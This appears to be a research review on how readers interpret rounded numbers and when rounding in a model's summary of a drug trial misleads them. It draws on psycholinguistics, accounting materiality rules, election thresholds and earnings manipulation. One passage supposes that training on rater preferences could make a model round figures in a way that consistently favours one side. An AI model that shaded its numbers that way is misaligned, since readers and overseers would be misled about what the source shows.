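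Experiment 3 reused the materials from Experiment 1, and 420 participants judged whether the speaker was right. They accepted 97% of the statements that matched the true count, 15% when the count was off by 3, 10% when it was off by 7 and 7% when it was off by 14. Katzir and Ariel had expected people to be more lenient in this task, because a statement only has to be compatible with the facts for people to call it right.

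When the number stated was higher than the true count, people were a little more accepting of round numerals: they accepted 15% of them and 6% of non-round ones. In a follow-up analysis of statements that were off by 3, the advantage of round numerals held up only for overstatements. Reporting 489 patients as "500" is an overstatement. If the result carries over to larger numbers, a few readers would accept "500" because it is round, but most would still call the statement wrong once they knew the true count.

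Katzir and Ariel offer two explanations for why readers who know that people round still don't hear round numerals as approximate. The first is that the exact meaning serves most purposes, so readers may save effort by not working out why the speaker chose that number. The second is that the speaker may not be trying to convey an approximation. Someone who counts 37 cars and says "40" may have decided that 40 is more convenient to tell people, and so intend to convey 40 itself. If so, the reader has understood the message correctly and the error is the speaker's. This fits Lauer's view that someone speaking loosely is still committed to the exact number.

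### Experiments that found approximate readings

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, found that people take round numbers less exactly than sharp ones. Their 120 participants read short scenes in which, for example, Bob buys an electric kettle, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and Bob answers "It cost 1,000 dollars". Participants then rated how likely various prices were, some round and others one to three dollars away from a round price. They strongly favoured the stated price over its close neighbour after a sharp number such as 1,001, but less so after a round number.

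Kao and colleagues explain this with a model of a listener who doesn't know what the speaker is trying to achieve and has to infer it along with the meaning. Leaving out the part about the speaker's feelings, the listener's belief that the true value is *s* after hearing the number *u* is

P(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × Σ P(*g*) × S(*u* | *s*, *g*), with the sum taken over the possible goals *g*.

P(*s*) is how plausible the value *s* was beforehand, and P(*g*) is the probability that the speaker has the goal *g*, such as giving the exact value or only a rounded one. S(*u* | *s*, *g*) is the probability that a speaker with that goal would choose the number *u*. Speakers prefer numbers that would give a literal-minded listener the right answer for their goal, and among those they prefer numbers that take less effort. The effort *C* that a number takes multiplies its chance of being chosen by e^(−*C*).

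For example, suppose the trial had either 489 or 500 patients, with equal probability, and the writer is equally likely to want to give the exact count or the nearest hundred.

1. A writer who wants to be exact writes the true number.
2. A writer who wants only the nearest hundred can use either number, because both round to 500. With the costs that best reproduced the difference between round and sharp numbers in the experiment, 1 for round and 3.4 for sharp, this writer chooses "500" about 92% of the time.
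3. For a reader who sees "500", the true count of 500 has a weight of 0.5 × (1 + 0.92) = 0.96, and 489 has a weight of 0.5 × (0 + 0.92) = 0.46.
4. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of 68% for 500 and 32% for 489.

A reader who sees "489" is 93% sure that it is exact. If round and sharp numbers took the same effort to use, the reader would be 75% sure that either kind was exact. Kao and colleagues likewise found that roundness had no effect in their model when every number took the same effort.

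In this example, a reader who sees "500" still thinks exactly 500 is the more likely count. Kao and colleagues' main comparison shows only that round numbers weaken the preference for the exact value, which can happen even when people still think the exact value is the best guess. But the example allows only one alternative to 500. If every count from 450 to 549 is equally likely beforehand, and multiples of ten are easier to say, the probability of exactly 500 falls to about 16%. Whether the model predicts a mostly exact or a mostly approximate reading therefore depends on how many nearby values the reader considers. The experiment can't show how many that is, because it offered only one neighbour for each round price, at most three dollars away, so participants could indicate that "1,000 dollars" might mean 1,002 but not that it might mean 980.

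The speaker's goals matter even more for exaggeration. People who heard Bob say that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars concluded that it had cost less and that he thought it too expensive. A version of the model that left out alternative goals predicted literal readings of such statements. So readers can take a number non-literally when its literal value is implausible and the conversation suggests another reason for saying it. A trial with 500 patients is plausible, so the summary's readers don't have this reason to read the number loosely.

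Williams and Power (2013), in *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions*, contradict Katzir and Ariel more directly. Their readers took round numbers as approximate and sharp numbers as precise when neither had an approximator such as "about". Adding an approximator made sharp numbers seem less precise but didn't change how readers understood round ones. This suggests that readers understand "about 500 patients" and "500 patients" the same way.

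Yet Williams and Power also found that writers use approximators such as "about" more often with round numbers than with sharp ones, so they add the word mostly where it seems to have no effect. One possible reason is that some readers would otherwise take the number as exact. On Lauer's account, the word also protects the writer, even if it doesn't change how readers understand the number.

### Why the results differ

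The tasks differ in what they show people and how they let them answer. Katzir and Ariel's Experiments 1 and 3 put the true count next to the stated one, so a participant who read "30 marbles" then learned that there were 33. Carter's theory implies that a sharp number makes small differences relevant, so revealing the true count may have made people stricter. This can explain only part of the result, because participants in Experiments 2a and 2b saw no true count and still mostly preferred the exact paraphrase. But those experiments required a yes or no answer, whereas Kao and colleagues let people spread their belief over several prices. A person who thinks 1,000 dollars is most likely but 1,002 is possible will show a halo on a rating scale and may still reject a paraphrase that mentions a range.

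Purpose probably matters more. Bob's friend wanted to know whether the kettle was expensive, and a few dollars make no difference to the answer. Katzir and Ariel deliberately gave no reason why anyone would want to know the number of marbles. Lasersohn, Carter and Hoek hold that the differences people can ignore depend on context, so without a purpose there is little reason to expect a halo. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that roundness alone makes a number sound approximate, but only weak evidence against theories that rely on context.

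The objects being counted may also have encouraged exact readings. Marbles in a bowl can be counted exactly, whereas measuring a length or a weight always involves some error. Katzir and Ariel point to an experiment by Beltrama and Schwarz in which participants judged measurements, such as "200" for a true value of 207.06, and 35% to 45% called the round number right, depending on the kind of person who said it. The decimals may also have made participants more willing to accept the round number, by making the true value look needlessly precise.

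The marble counts were also small, and Winter, Woodin and Lorson (2024) argue in *Rounding and magnitude* that halos widen as numbers grow. In two large collections of English text, they found that round numbers are especially over-represented among large numbers. They also found that a jigsaw puzzle sold as having 1,000 pieces may have 1,024, while a 50-piece puzzle is more likely to have exactly 50. These findings are evidence about how writers and manufacturers use numbers, and readers may not make the same allowance, but they are a reason not to assume that people treat "500 patients" as they treat "30 marbles".

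The mismatches in Katzir and Ariel's experiments were also proportionally larger than the trial's. The smallest was 3 on a stated count of 90, or 3.3%, and reporting 27 as 30 is off by 10% of the stated number. Reporting 489 as 500 is off by only 2.2%. They found no effect of the numeral's size among the statements that were off by 3, but they suggest their numbers may have been too close together to reveal one. The 15% acceptance rate could therefore be too low for "500 patients". But a trial's patient count is a whole number that somebody had to record, so it is more like the marbles than like a length.

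How readers take a number may also depend on who gives it. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, found that a precise price such as $29.75 influences people's estimates more than a round one such as $30, but only when the number is relevant to the task and comes from a human communicator. The stories about John and Bob presented them as people. If readers treat a model's summary as machine output, they may not ask why it gave 500 instead of 489, and would then have less reason to suspect rounding. People may be more willing to treat a chatbot as a communicator now than in 2013, so this needs testing on readers of today's summaries.

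### Asking the right people

Someone who checks a summary against its source sees both 489 and 500 and decides whether 500 is a fair description of 489. Participants in Experiment 1 were in the same position and were fairly tolerant of round numerals. The summary's readers see only "500", like the participants in Experiments 2a and 2b, who rarely took a bare numeral as approximate. If ten annotators approve "500 patients", they have shown that the rounding is acceptable practice, but not that readers will know the number is rounded.

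A judge could find that out by giving the summary alone to people like its intended readers and asking for the smallest and largest number of patients the trial could have had. If most of them answer 500 to both, the summary has given them a false belief. For the response rate, a better question is whether the drug met the 40% requirement, because a reader may understand that "40%" is rounded and still conclude that the drug passed.

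These experiments weaken one defence of writing "500 patients" without "about", which is that everyone knows a round number is approximate. Anyone defending it has to rely more on the argument that readers won't use the last two digits, so a mistaken belief about them does no harm.

### Ways to mark the rounding

The simplest way for a writer to keep a round number and mark it as rounded is to add "about". If Williams and Power are right, the word is redundant before "500" but takes almost no effort to read, while many readers need it if Katzir and Ariel are right. A judge can therefore recommend "about 500 patients" without deciding which view is correct.

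Readers can't tell from "about" how far off a number may be. Ferson and colleagues sketched a possible fixed code for approximators, in which "about 500" would cover everything from 300 to 700. People read "about" much more strictly, and nearly half of the ranges they gave for it were narrower than ordinary rounding implies. For example, "about 2,300" should cover at least 2,250 to 2,350, but many people gave a range less than 100 wide. Some readers of "about 500 patients" may therefore rule out 489. People gave similar ranges for "around", "roughly" and "approximately", so using one of those instead makes little difference.

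"About" can also get lost when people pass the number on. After reading "about 30 marbles", 31% of participants in Experiment 2a and 68% in Experiment 2b agreed that, according to the speaker, there were 30. A writer who reads "about 500 patients" the same way could shorten it to "500 patients", and the next reader may take that as exact.

Some approximators also show the direction of the rounding, which Williams and Power count among their uses. "Almost 500 patients" tells readers that the true count is lower. "Nearly" is less reliable. Ferson and colleagues found that some people took it to mean a value below the number, while others gave a range on both sides of it. This ambiguity hardly matters for the patient count, but it matters for the response rate, because a reader who takes "nearly 40%" to include 41% won't know that the drug failed.

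A range ("between 450 and 550 patients") or a stated granularity ("500 patients, to the nearest hundred") shows how far off the number could be. But both are longer and less precise than "489 patients", so they make little sense for a single number that the writer could have copied. A range may also suggest that the trial's staff weren't sure how many patients they had. Stating the granularity works better for a table, where one note can cover every entry.

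The exact figure leaves the least room for misunderstanding, but it is harder to remember. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave people news stories with either precise or rounded numbers, then asked them to recall the numbers approximately and make estimates from them. Those who read rounded numbers came closer to the precise values. By the next day, a reader of "500 patients" may therefore have a better idea of the trial's size than a reader of "489 patients". Writing "almost 500 patients (489)" offers some of both benefits.

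*Risk estimates from an online risk calculator are more believable* also reports that adding decimal places to people's risk estimates brought little or no benefit and made the estimates somewhat harder to recall and believe, so it recommends rounding to whole numbers. That is sensible when nobody will compare the risk with a cut-off. In the trial, however, it would turn 39.6% into 40% and remove the digit readers need to tell whether the result meets the cut-off.

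The same wording can therefore repair one of the trial's numbers and fail to repair the other:

| Wording | Patient count (489) | Response rate (39.6%, with 40% required) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare round number | "500": many readers may take it as exact | "40%": readers will think the drug passed |
| "About" | Shows that the number is approximate, but not by how much | Doesn't show whether the drug passed |
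| "Almost" | Also shows that the true count is lower | Shows that the drug fell short, but not by how much |
| Stated granularity | "To the nearest hundred" gives a range of 450 up to 550 | "To the nearest whole percentage" gives a range with the threshold inside it |
| Exact figure | Correct, but harder to remember | Shows that the drug fell short, and by how much |

A general instruction to "mark rounded numbers as approximate" would fix the patient count but leave the response rate misleading. For the response rate, the writer has to say which side of the threshold the result was on, as in "39.6%, just below the required 40%".

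## Checking whether the dropped digits matter to the reader

Adding "about" to a round number shows readers that digits are missing, but it doesn't help someone who needs those digits. The same rounding can be harmless in one summary and misleading in another, depending on what readers want to find out.

### Comparing the rounding cell with the possible answers

A question under discussion groups the possible values of a number by the answer they give. For "Did the drug meet the 40% requirement?", response rates below 40% mean no, and rates of 40% or more mean yes. Rounding is harmless for a given question if every value that rounds to the reported number gives the same answer, and can mislead otherwise.

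A judge can apply the test in four steps:

1. Write down the question that the text is there to answer.
2. Find the values at which the answer changes.
3. Work out the rounding cell of the reported number.
4. Check whether any of the values from step 2 lies inside the cell.

If the reader wants to know roughly how large the trial was, "500 patients" is acceptable, because every count from 450 up to 550 means a trial of several hundred people. If the reader wants to know about approval, and the cutoff is 40%, then "40%" is not acceptable, because the values that round to it fall on both sides of the cutoff.

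A cell that spans two answers doesn't always lead readers to the wrong one:

| Source number | Reported number | A reader who takes it as exact | A reader who knows that it is rounded to a whole percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.6% | 40% | Wrongly concludes that the drug passed | Can't tell whether the drug passed |
| 40.3% | 40% | Correctly concludes that the drug passed | Can't tell whether the drug passed |
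| 42.8% | 43% | Correctly concludes that the drug passed | Correctly concludes that the drug passed |

In Katzir and Ariel's experiments, most readers took round numbers as exact. Rounding 39.6% to 40% is therefore a serious error because it would mislead most readers about approval, while rounding 40.3% to 40% is a minor one that would only leave careful readers unsure.

Rounding does the most damage when the threshold is itself a round number, as thresholds tend to be. A round number sits in the middle of the range of values that round to it, so some results below the threshold round up to it. With a threshold of 40%, rounding to whole percentages makes every result from 39.5% to just under 40% look like a pass. A threshold of 39.5% would avoid this, because results just below it round to 39% and results at or just above it round to 40%.

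Whether a rounded number passes the test depends on the reader's question. "500 patients" fails if the reader is compiling a review that includes only trials with at least 500 patients. It also fails if the reader asks for the exact count, since every whole number is then a separate answer. Vaguer questions allow more rounding. "A fairly large trial" has no exact cutoff, but two trials just on either side of any plausible one hardly differ, so rounding across it does little harm.

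### Differences, totals and products

Readers also calculate with the numbers in a summary, and rounding can change the conclusion they reach even when each number looks fine by itself.

Suppose a study followed 10,000 patients on each of two drugs, and 4.6% of one group and 5.4% of the other had serious side effects. A model that rounds to whole percentages will write 5% for both. Each figure moves by only 0.4 percentage points, but the difference of 80 patients between the drugs disappears. A reader who wants to know which drug is safer needs that difference, and two figures of 5% could come from rates almost one point apart in either direction. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Rates of 4.4% and 4.6% become 4% and 5%, which makes the gap look five times as large as it is.

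How much a lost difference matters depends on how many patients were in each group. If each group had only 240 patients, 4.6% and 5.4% would be 11 and 13 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of two. "About 5% in both groups" would then be a fair summary of what the study showed about the drugs. With 10,000 patients in each group, the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is a much less likely explanation and the summary should keep the decimals.

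If a writer rounds every number to the same scale, a larger number can become equal to a smaller one but can't fall below it. The order can reverse if the writer mixes scales. For example, if a summary says the drug trial had "500 patients" and an earlier trial had "496 patients", the drug trial looks larger, although it actually had 489. Rounding is even riskier when readers subtract. If 470 of the 489 patients completed the trial, 19 dropped out, but a reader who sees "500 enrolled and 470 completed" will count 30, so a 2.2% error in enrolment becomes a 58% error in the number of dropouts.

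Rounded shares often don't add up to 100%, even when each is rounded correctly. Suppose that 39.6% of patients responded to the drug, 33.7% stayed the same and 26.7% got worse. These add up to 100%, but the rounded shares, 40%, 34% and 27%, add up to 101%. With three shares, the rounded total is 100% only if the first two rounding errors, each between −0.5 and 0.5, add up to a number in that same range. If the decimals are evenly spread, about one set in four adds up to 99% or 101% instead. With four shares, about one set in three does.

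An odd total doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know which outcome was most common, but it can mislead one who adds shares. Adding 40% and 34% gives 74%, while 73.3% of patients responded or stayed the same. Some writers avoid the odd total by making the shares add up to 100%. One common method rounds every share down, then gives the missing points to the shares that lost the most in rounding. Here it produces 39%, 34% and 27%. The 39% isn't a correct rounding of 39.6%, although readers will rightly conclude from it that the drug fell short. A judge who finds a share that is one point off should therefore add up all the shares before calling it a copying error.

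Multiplying a rounded number by a fixed amount leaves the percentage error unchanged but makes the absolute error larger. Suppose a treatment costs $1,460 per patient, the model writes "$1,500", and a health service with a budget of $370 million wants to treat 250,000 patients. The true cost is $365 million, which the service can afford, but a reader who uses the rounded figure will get $375 million and conclude that it can't. To catch this, a judge has to multiply the whole rounding cell, from $1,450 up to $1,550 per patient, by the number of patients. The result runs from $362.5 million up to $387.5 million. The budget falls inside that range, so a reader can't tell from the rounded figure whether the service can afford the treatment.

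Repeated multiplication makes the percentage error grow as well. Growth of 1.4% a year compounds to 52% over 30 years, but if the rate is rounded to 1%, it compounds to 35%.

Round numbers make calculation easier. Katzir and Ariel describe an experiment by Solt and colleagues in which people doing sums with clock times were faster and more accurate when the starting time was round. But it is safer to calculate first and round the result, and a model that can predict which calculation the reader will need can do that calculation for them.

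### How speakers adjust to what is at stake

People who round in conversation pay some attention to what the listener will do with the number. In 2002, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, reported three experiments in which experimenters asked strangers in France for the time. The experimenters didn't look at the time on the watches, so the researchers had to estimate how many people had rounded. A fifth of all times end in a multiple of five minutes anyway. If *P* is the percentage of answers that were multiples of five, the estimated share of people who rounded is therefore

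(*P* − 20) / 80.

When the asker was setting a watch, for example, 59.5% of answers were multiples of five, which gives 49%.

| Experiment | Situation | Answers counted | Estimated share who rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person asked had an analogue watch | 49 | 97% |
| 1 | Person asked had a digital watch | 38 | 57% |
| 2 | Asker gave no reason | 44 | 94% |
| 2 | Asker was setting a watch | 42 | 49% |
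| 3 | Asker had an appointment in 16 to 30 minutes | 40 | 97% |
| 3 | Asker had an appointment within 14 minutes | 59 | 75% |

When asked the time, more than half of the people with digital watches rounded it, although reading out the display would have taken less effort. Van der Henst and colleagues take this as evidence that speakers go to some trouble to make an answer easier for the listener. In the second experiment, the asker held up a watch and said it was going wrong, and the share of people who rounded fell by about half.

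The third experiment gave people a subtler clue. The asker always mentioned an appointment, and only the time left until it varied. At 3:08, telling someone with a 3:30 appointment that it is 3:10 makes the time left seem like 20 minutes instead of 22. At 3:28, saying "3:30" makes it seem like none instead of two minutes. The rounding is two minutes in both cases, but the listener cares about the time left, and a two-minute error matters more when that time is short.

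Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that speakers care less about whether their words are strictly true than about whether listeners will draw true conclusions from them. The test with rounding cells applies the same standard to written numbers. But about half of the people in the second experiment rounded the time even for someone who was setting a watch. The researchers attribute this to the speakers' laziness, doubts about their own watches, or both. Neither reason applies to a model that has "39.6%" in its source. The fact that people often round this way is therefore a weak defence of a model's rounding, because people also round when the listener needs the digits.

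Mühlenbernd and Solt (2022), in *Modeling (im)precision in context*, tested whether people round differently for different listeners. They asked 499 participants to imagine that they had witnessed a car accident and showed them a picture of a clock with the time it happened. Participants then typed an answer to either a police officer taking a statement or a neighbour at a party. Those who had seen a time one to four minutes from 8:30 rounded it more often for the neighbour than for the police officer (*p* < 0.001).

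Mühlenbernd and Solt then built a model in which a speaker gives each possible answer a score:

score = informativity + *w*<sub>R</sub> × roundness + *w*<sub>A</sub> × accuracy − cost.

Informativity measures how close the listener's guess will come to the truth, accuracy is the chance that the answer is literally true, and longer answers are penalised more. The weights *w*<sub>R</sub> and *w*<sub>A</sub> measure how much the speaker cares about roundness and accuracy. The values that best matched the participants' answers were *w*<sub>R</sub> = 0.46 and *w*<sub>A</sub> = 0.22 for the police officer, and *w*<sub>R</sub> = 0.66 and *w*<sub>A</sub> = 0.02 for the neighbour.

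If a witness saw 8:31, "8:30" scores 1 for roundness and 0 for accuracy, while "8:31" scores 0 for roundness and 1 for accuracy. Saying "8:30" therefore gains 0.46 − 0.22 = 0.24 over "8:31" with the police officer and 0.66 − 0.02 = 0.64 with the neighbour. In both cases the witness has to weigh this gain against the information that rounding loses. "About 8:30" scores 1 on both but takes more words.

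The weights come from the same answers that the model reproduces, so they describe what people did but don't prove why. But a version with the same weights for both listeners matched the answers less well, and the reasons participants gave also suggest that the weights differed between listeners. Participants mentioned accuracy or truthfulness in 28 of 231 explanations from the police setting and 20 of 244 from the party, and the speaker's own ease in 7 and 22 respectively. A witness statement is more formal than a chat at a party, though, so some people may have been responding to the formality rather than to what the officer needed.

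Both studies suggest that a model's rounding should be compared with what careful writers do for the same readers. Journalists often write "500 patients" for a general audience, but this doesn't show that the author of a briefing for regulators may do so.

### What accountants do with small errors

Accountants face a similar problem when they find small errors in a company's accounts. They call an error material if it matters to the people who use the accounts, and a common rule of thumb treats errors below 5% as immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects relying on that rule alone. It was issued by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies report.

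The bulletin begins with a company whose errors overstate its net income and earnings per share by 4%. The managers and auditor decide the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The SEC staff disagreed. They accepted the 5% rule as a first step but called measuring an error's size "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality". An error is material if a reasonable person relying on the accounts would probably think it important.

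The staff listed circumstances in which a small error may be material, such as when it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. In the bulletin's case, the 4% is two cents a share, so the company earned about 50 cents. If analysts had expected 51, the extra two cents would make the company appear to have beaten the forecast. An error can also turn a loss into a profit. A company with revenue of $996 million and costs of $998 million has lost $2 million, but if someone rounds only the revenue to $1 billion, a change of 0.4%, the company seems to have made $2 million.

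The list also includes masking a trend and affecting whether the company complies with loan terms or regulations. Rounding 39.6% to 40% changes the number by 1.0%, well under the 5% rule, but it affects whether the drug appears to meet a regulatory requirement. A checker that accepts any rounding within a fixed percentage makes the mistake the SEC staff warned against.

Two more of the staff's points apply to summaries. They allow more room for error in estimates than in items that people can measure precisely. By that standard, a judge should tolerate more rounding in a forecast of next year's patient numbers than in a count of patients already enrolled. The staff also require auditors to check how errors affect subtotals and totals, but warn that one error doesn't excuse another. If a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount, its profit is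 correct but its accounts are misleading. Likewise, a model that rounds one group of patients up and another down may get the total right and still misreport both groups.

An error's size alone doesn't determine whether it is material, and even a large one can be immaterial. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied correspondence between companies and the SEC and found that in most cases managers judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. Managers have an interest in reaching that verdict, so this is better evidence of how companies apply the standard than of how they should. Still, a large rounding error can also be immaterial. Writing "500" for 462 patients changes the number by 8.2%, but a reader who wants only the rough size of the trial loses nothing.

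The comparison is limited because the bulletin is about departures from accounting rules. Nobody calls it an error when a company states its accounts in millions of dollars and labels them that way. A model that writes "500 patients" without saying the number is rounded is somewhere between these two cases.

### When nobody knows the reader's question

A model usually can't know what every reader will want to find out, since a regulator, a journalist and a researcher comparing trials may all read the same summary. If a judge is allowed to think up a question after seeing the summary, almost any rounding will fail.

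The accountants' "reasonable person" standard partly resolves this objection, because the judge needs to consider only the questions that likely readers would probably ask. "500" would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the trial had an odd or even number of patients, but writers don't have to prepare for that question.

The task often determines which questions those are. "Summarise this trial for the approval committee" makes the 40% requirement the main issue, while "summarise this report" leaves the main issue open. But if the summary mentions the requirement, readers will want to know whether the drug met it, whatever the instructions were. Relying on the task also has a weakness, because people reuse summaries for purposes that nobody stated.

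A model or a judge can also check whether the source gives another value for the same quantity, such as a target, a legal limit or a competitor's result. If that value would round to the same number, the summary should keep enough digits to separate the two. If the difference turns out not to matter to the reader, the summary is only a digit or two longer.

German election officials follow a rule of this kind, because a party normally needs 5% of the vote to enter the federal parliament. In the provisional result of the February 2025 election, the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin, 2025) rounded the parties' shares to one decimal place except close to the threshold, and so listed the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance at 4.97%. Rounding to one decimal place would have given 5.0% and hidden the party's shortfall, which DW's *Sahra Wagenknecht* (2025) put at 13,435 votes. In the final result,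 the Bundeswahlleiterin used three decimal places for any party that had just missed the threshold.

Weber-Wulff (1992), in *Rounding error changes Parliament makeup*, described a state election in Schleswig-Holstein in which a computer's rounding error at the 5% threshold changed the makeup of the parliament.

Searching for thresholds works well for elections because the law fixes the threshold and everyone involved knows it. But a trial report might never mention the 40% requirement, so a search of the source would not find it. The search would also miss the size of another trial that the reader has in mind.

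Keeping the exact figure protects readers whose questions nobody foresaw, because they can round "489" themselves but can't recover it from "500". The SEC staff say that a company is unlikely to be acting reasonably if it leaves even an immaterial error in place when it could correct it with little expense or delay. Similar reasoning applies to a model, which can copy "489" with almost no effort.

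Van der Henst and colleagues argue for the opposite default, at least for telling the time. Most appointments, television programmes and university courses start on the hour or half hour, and only train timetables regularly use single minutes. A round answer will therefore rarely leave a stranger who gives no reason for asking worse off, and it is easier to take in. The argument depends on knowing what people usually do with the time. The same reasoning gives different results for the two numbers in the trial, because people often compare response rates with a cut-off but seldom compare patient counts with one.

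For the patient count, the choice can be close. Suppose reading "489" takes each reader half a second longer than "500", and one reader in 500 needs the exact count and spends five minutes finding it in the report. Over 500 readers, rounding saves roughly 250 seconds of reading and adds 300 seconds of searching. With slightly different assumptions, rounding would save time overall, so a judge has little reason to insist on either version. For the response rate, the rare reader who needs the missing digit may recommend a drug that failed, and no saving in reading time makes up for that.

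If a summary gave all twenty of its figures exactly, readers would also find it hard to notice the two that matter. A sensible policy is to keep the digits of any number that the task or the source compares with something, and to allow rounding elsewhere if it makes the text easier to read. When a judge can't establish who the readers are, the judge should state the question that the verdict depends on.

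## Checking whether the rounding favours one side

Every number in a summary can pass the checks so far while the summary as a whole misleads, because all the roundings push the reader the same way. Suppose that the trial report also compares the drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment), and the model rounds everything to whole percentages:

| | Drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded, in the source | 39.6% | 33.4% | 6.2 points |
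| Responded, in the summary | 40% | 33% | 7 points |
| Serious side effects, in the source | 4.4% | 2.6% | 1.8 points |
| Serious side effects, in the summary | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

Rounding changed none of the four rates by more than 0.4 points. But in the source, the drug helps about 3.4 extra patients for each extra patient it harms, and in the summary it helps seven.

A fixed rule produced this tilt by luck, since other source numbers would have rounded the other way. A writer who chooses the precision separately for each number can produce a tilt on purpose, for example by rounding side effects of 4.4% to "4%" but leaving a response rate of 40.3% as it is, because rounding would lower it. Every number is then either exact or correctly rounded, and a judge who looks only at the rounded ones will miss the writer's choice to leave others unrounded.

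### Lying, misleading and loosely true numbers

On the usual account, lying is saying something one believes to be false, while misleading is giving someone a false belief in another way, often by saying something true. Jennifer Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) discusses a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. The doctor knows the son has just died, but answers truthfully that he was happy and healthy when the doctor saw him yesterday. Many people think this is better than lying. Saul argues that misleading is generally no better morally, although a speaker's preference for it may reveal something about their character.

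Critics disagree about whether lying or misleading is worse. Jonathan Webber argues that lying does more damage, because a liar loses credibility for both what they say and what they imply, while someone who misleads loses it only for what they imply. Clea Rees argues that misleading is worse because it exploits more of the listener's trust. Webber's argument fits summaries well. A reader who discovers false numbers in a summary can't rely on any of its numbers, but one who discovers that its correct roundings all favour one side can still rely on each source number being within the range that rounds to the reported figure.

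Theories of round numbers disagree about whether a writer who knows the count is 489 and writes "500" could be lying. Lasersohn and Lauer treat the sentence as false, so it could be a lie if the writer expects readers to take it as exact. Krifka treats it as true on a coarse scale, so at worst it misleads. Cummins and Franke (2021), in *Rational Interpretation of Numerical Quantity in Argumentative Contexts*, consider speakers who avoid saying anything false but are willing to mislead if they can plausibly deny it. Loosely true numbers suit such speakers because they can defend any one of them by saying "I was rounding", though that defence is much weaker for twenty roundings that all favour the same side.

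Both words usually imply something about the speaker's beliefs or intentions, and people disagree about whether language models have any. Without settling that dispute, a judge can still ask whether a sentence is false as its readers will understand it, whether they will draw a false conclusion, and whether the errors tend to favour one side. Training could produce that tendency without any intention on the model's part, if the people who rated summaries preferred the more impressive ones. The distinction between the two words still matters for repairs, because an editor can correct a false number by itself but has to reconsider the precision of the whole text when the numbers are individually correct and jointly misleading.

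### Numbers chosen to persuade

Suppose a speaker wants a crowd to seem as large as possible without saying anything false. If there are 98 people, Cummins and Franke expect the speaker to say "a hundred". If there are 102, "a hundred" would understate the crowd's size, so "more than a hundred" is better. Someone promoting the drug would likewise write "500 patients" for 489 but "more than 500" for 512.

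Readers who know that a writer's rounding favours one side can correct for it. If an even-handed writer rounds to the nearest hundred, "500" means somewhere between 450 and 550, and 500 is a reasonable guess. If a promoter writes "500", the range is only 450 to 500, so a better guess is about 475.

The largest true number isn't always the most persuasive. Cummins and Franke measure how strongly a statement *u* supports a conclusion *G* by

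strength = log [P(*u* | *G*) / P(*u* | not *G*)],

which is positive if the statement is more likely to be true when the conclusion is true. In their example, a conference will succeed only if more than 120 people register, and every number from 0 to 200 is equally likely.

1. "More than 100 people registered" is certain to be true if the conference succeeds and has a probability of 1/6 if it fails, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 6.
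2. For "more than 110" the ratio is 12 (Cummins and Franke give 11, which is a slip), so this seems to be the better argument.
3. But listeners often hear an upper limit too. Suppose that nine times in ten they take "more than 100" to imply "not more than 150", and "more than 110" to imply "not more than 120".
4. If the speaker has to avoid false implications as well as false statements, the ratio falls to about 2.6 for "more than 100" and 1.2 for "more than 110".

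The rounder, weaker claim is now the better argument. The probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why a writer trying to persuade might use a less precise number even when the exact one is favourable.

A reader who suspects a writer of rounding to favour one side should ask what the writer could have said if the conclusion were false. Cummins and Franke propose that the reader become more confident in the conclusion only if the actual statement is stronger than that. They quote Bill Bryson's joke about an advertisement in which a car beats one rival on handling, another on mileage and a third on repair costs. If the car had beaten all three in any category, the advertiser would presumably have mentioned it. Similarly, a reader who sees "4%" for side effects beside "40.3%" for responses has some reason to suspect that the missing decimal was unfavourable.

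To see whether real writers behave this way, Cummins and Franke collected public statements by 39 British universities about a national assessment of research in 2014. League tables ranked the universities by average grade and by "research power", which is the average grade multiplied by the number of staff assessed. Of the 19 universities that ranked higher on average grade, nine mentioned that ranking and none mentioned research power. Of the 19 that ranked higher on research power, 11 gave priority to that ranking and two to average grade.

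The universities also chose their round numbers carefully. Ten statements placed a whole university in the "top" so many. All ten used a round cutoff, and no smaller one that was equally prominent was available. Essex ranked 22nd for "research intensity" but claimed to be in the top 20 research universities, which is true if two specialist institutes above it don't count as universities.

But many universities also made surprisingly weak claims. Several said they had some "world-leading" research, which was true of 151 of the 154 institutions assessed. A reader who assumed that each university had chosen its strongest argument would have underrated some that were above average. A weak or rounded claim is therefore a reason to check the source, but it doesn't prove that the source is unfavourable.

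### The missing fours in company earnings

Companies provide strong evidence of purposeful rounding because they publish enough data for outsiders to reconstruct the dropped digits. They report earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, to the nearest cent. *Don't Fear the Four*, from the Zicklin School of Business, explains that earnings of 13.4 cents round down to 13. If managers can raise earnings by a tenth of a cent, to 13.5, the reported figure becomes 14.

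In *Quadrophobia* (2009), Grundfest and Malenko looked for signs that managers do this. They recalculated earnings to a tenth of a cent from the filings of 22,460 companies between 1980 and 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. If nobody interfered, each digit should appear in the tenths place about 10% of the time, but fours appeared less often. A later version covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 1980 to 2013, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. The law firm Davis Polk's *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated* gives the share of fours in that version as 8.5%, which is about 15% fewer than expected.

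Quarters with losses make a good control, because if managers simply disliked the digit four, it would be rare in those quarters too. A company that loses 13.5 cents a share reports a loss of 14 cents, so its managers would prefer 13.4. The *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* shows that the pattern reverses. In loss-making quarters, each tenths digit from one to four appears between 10.3% and 11.1% of the time, and each from five to nine between 9.4% and 9.6%.

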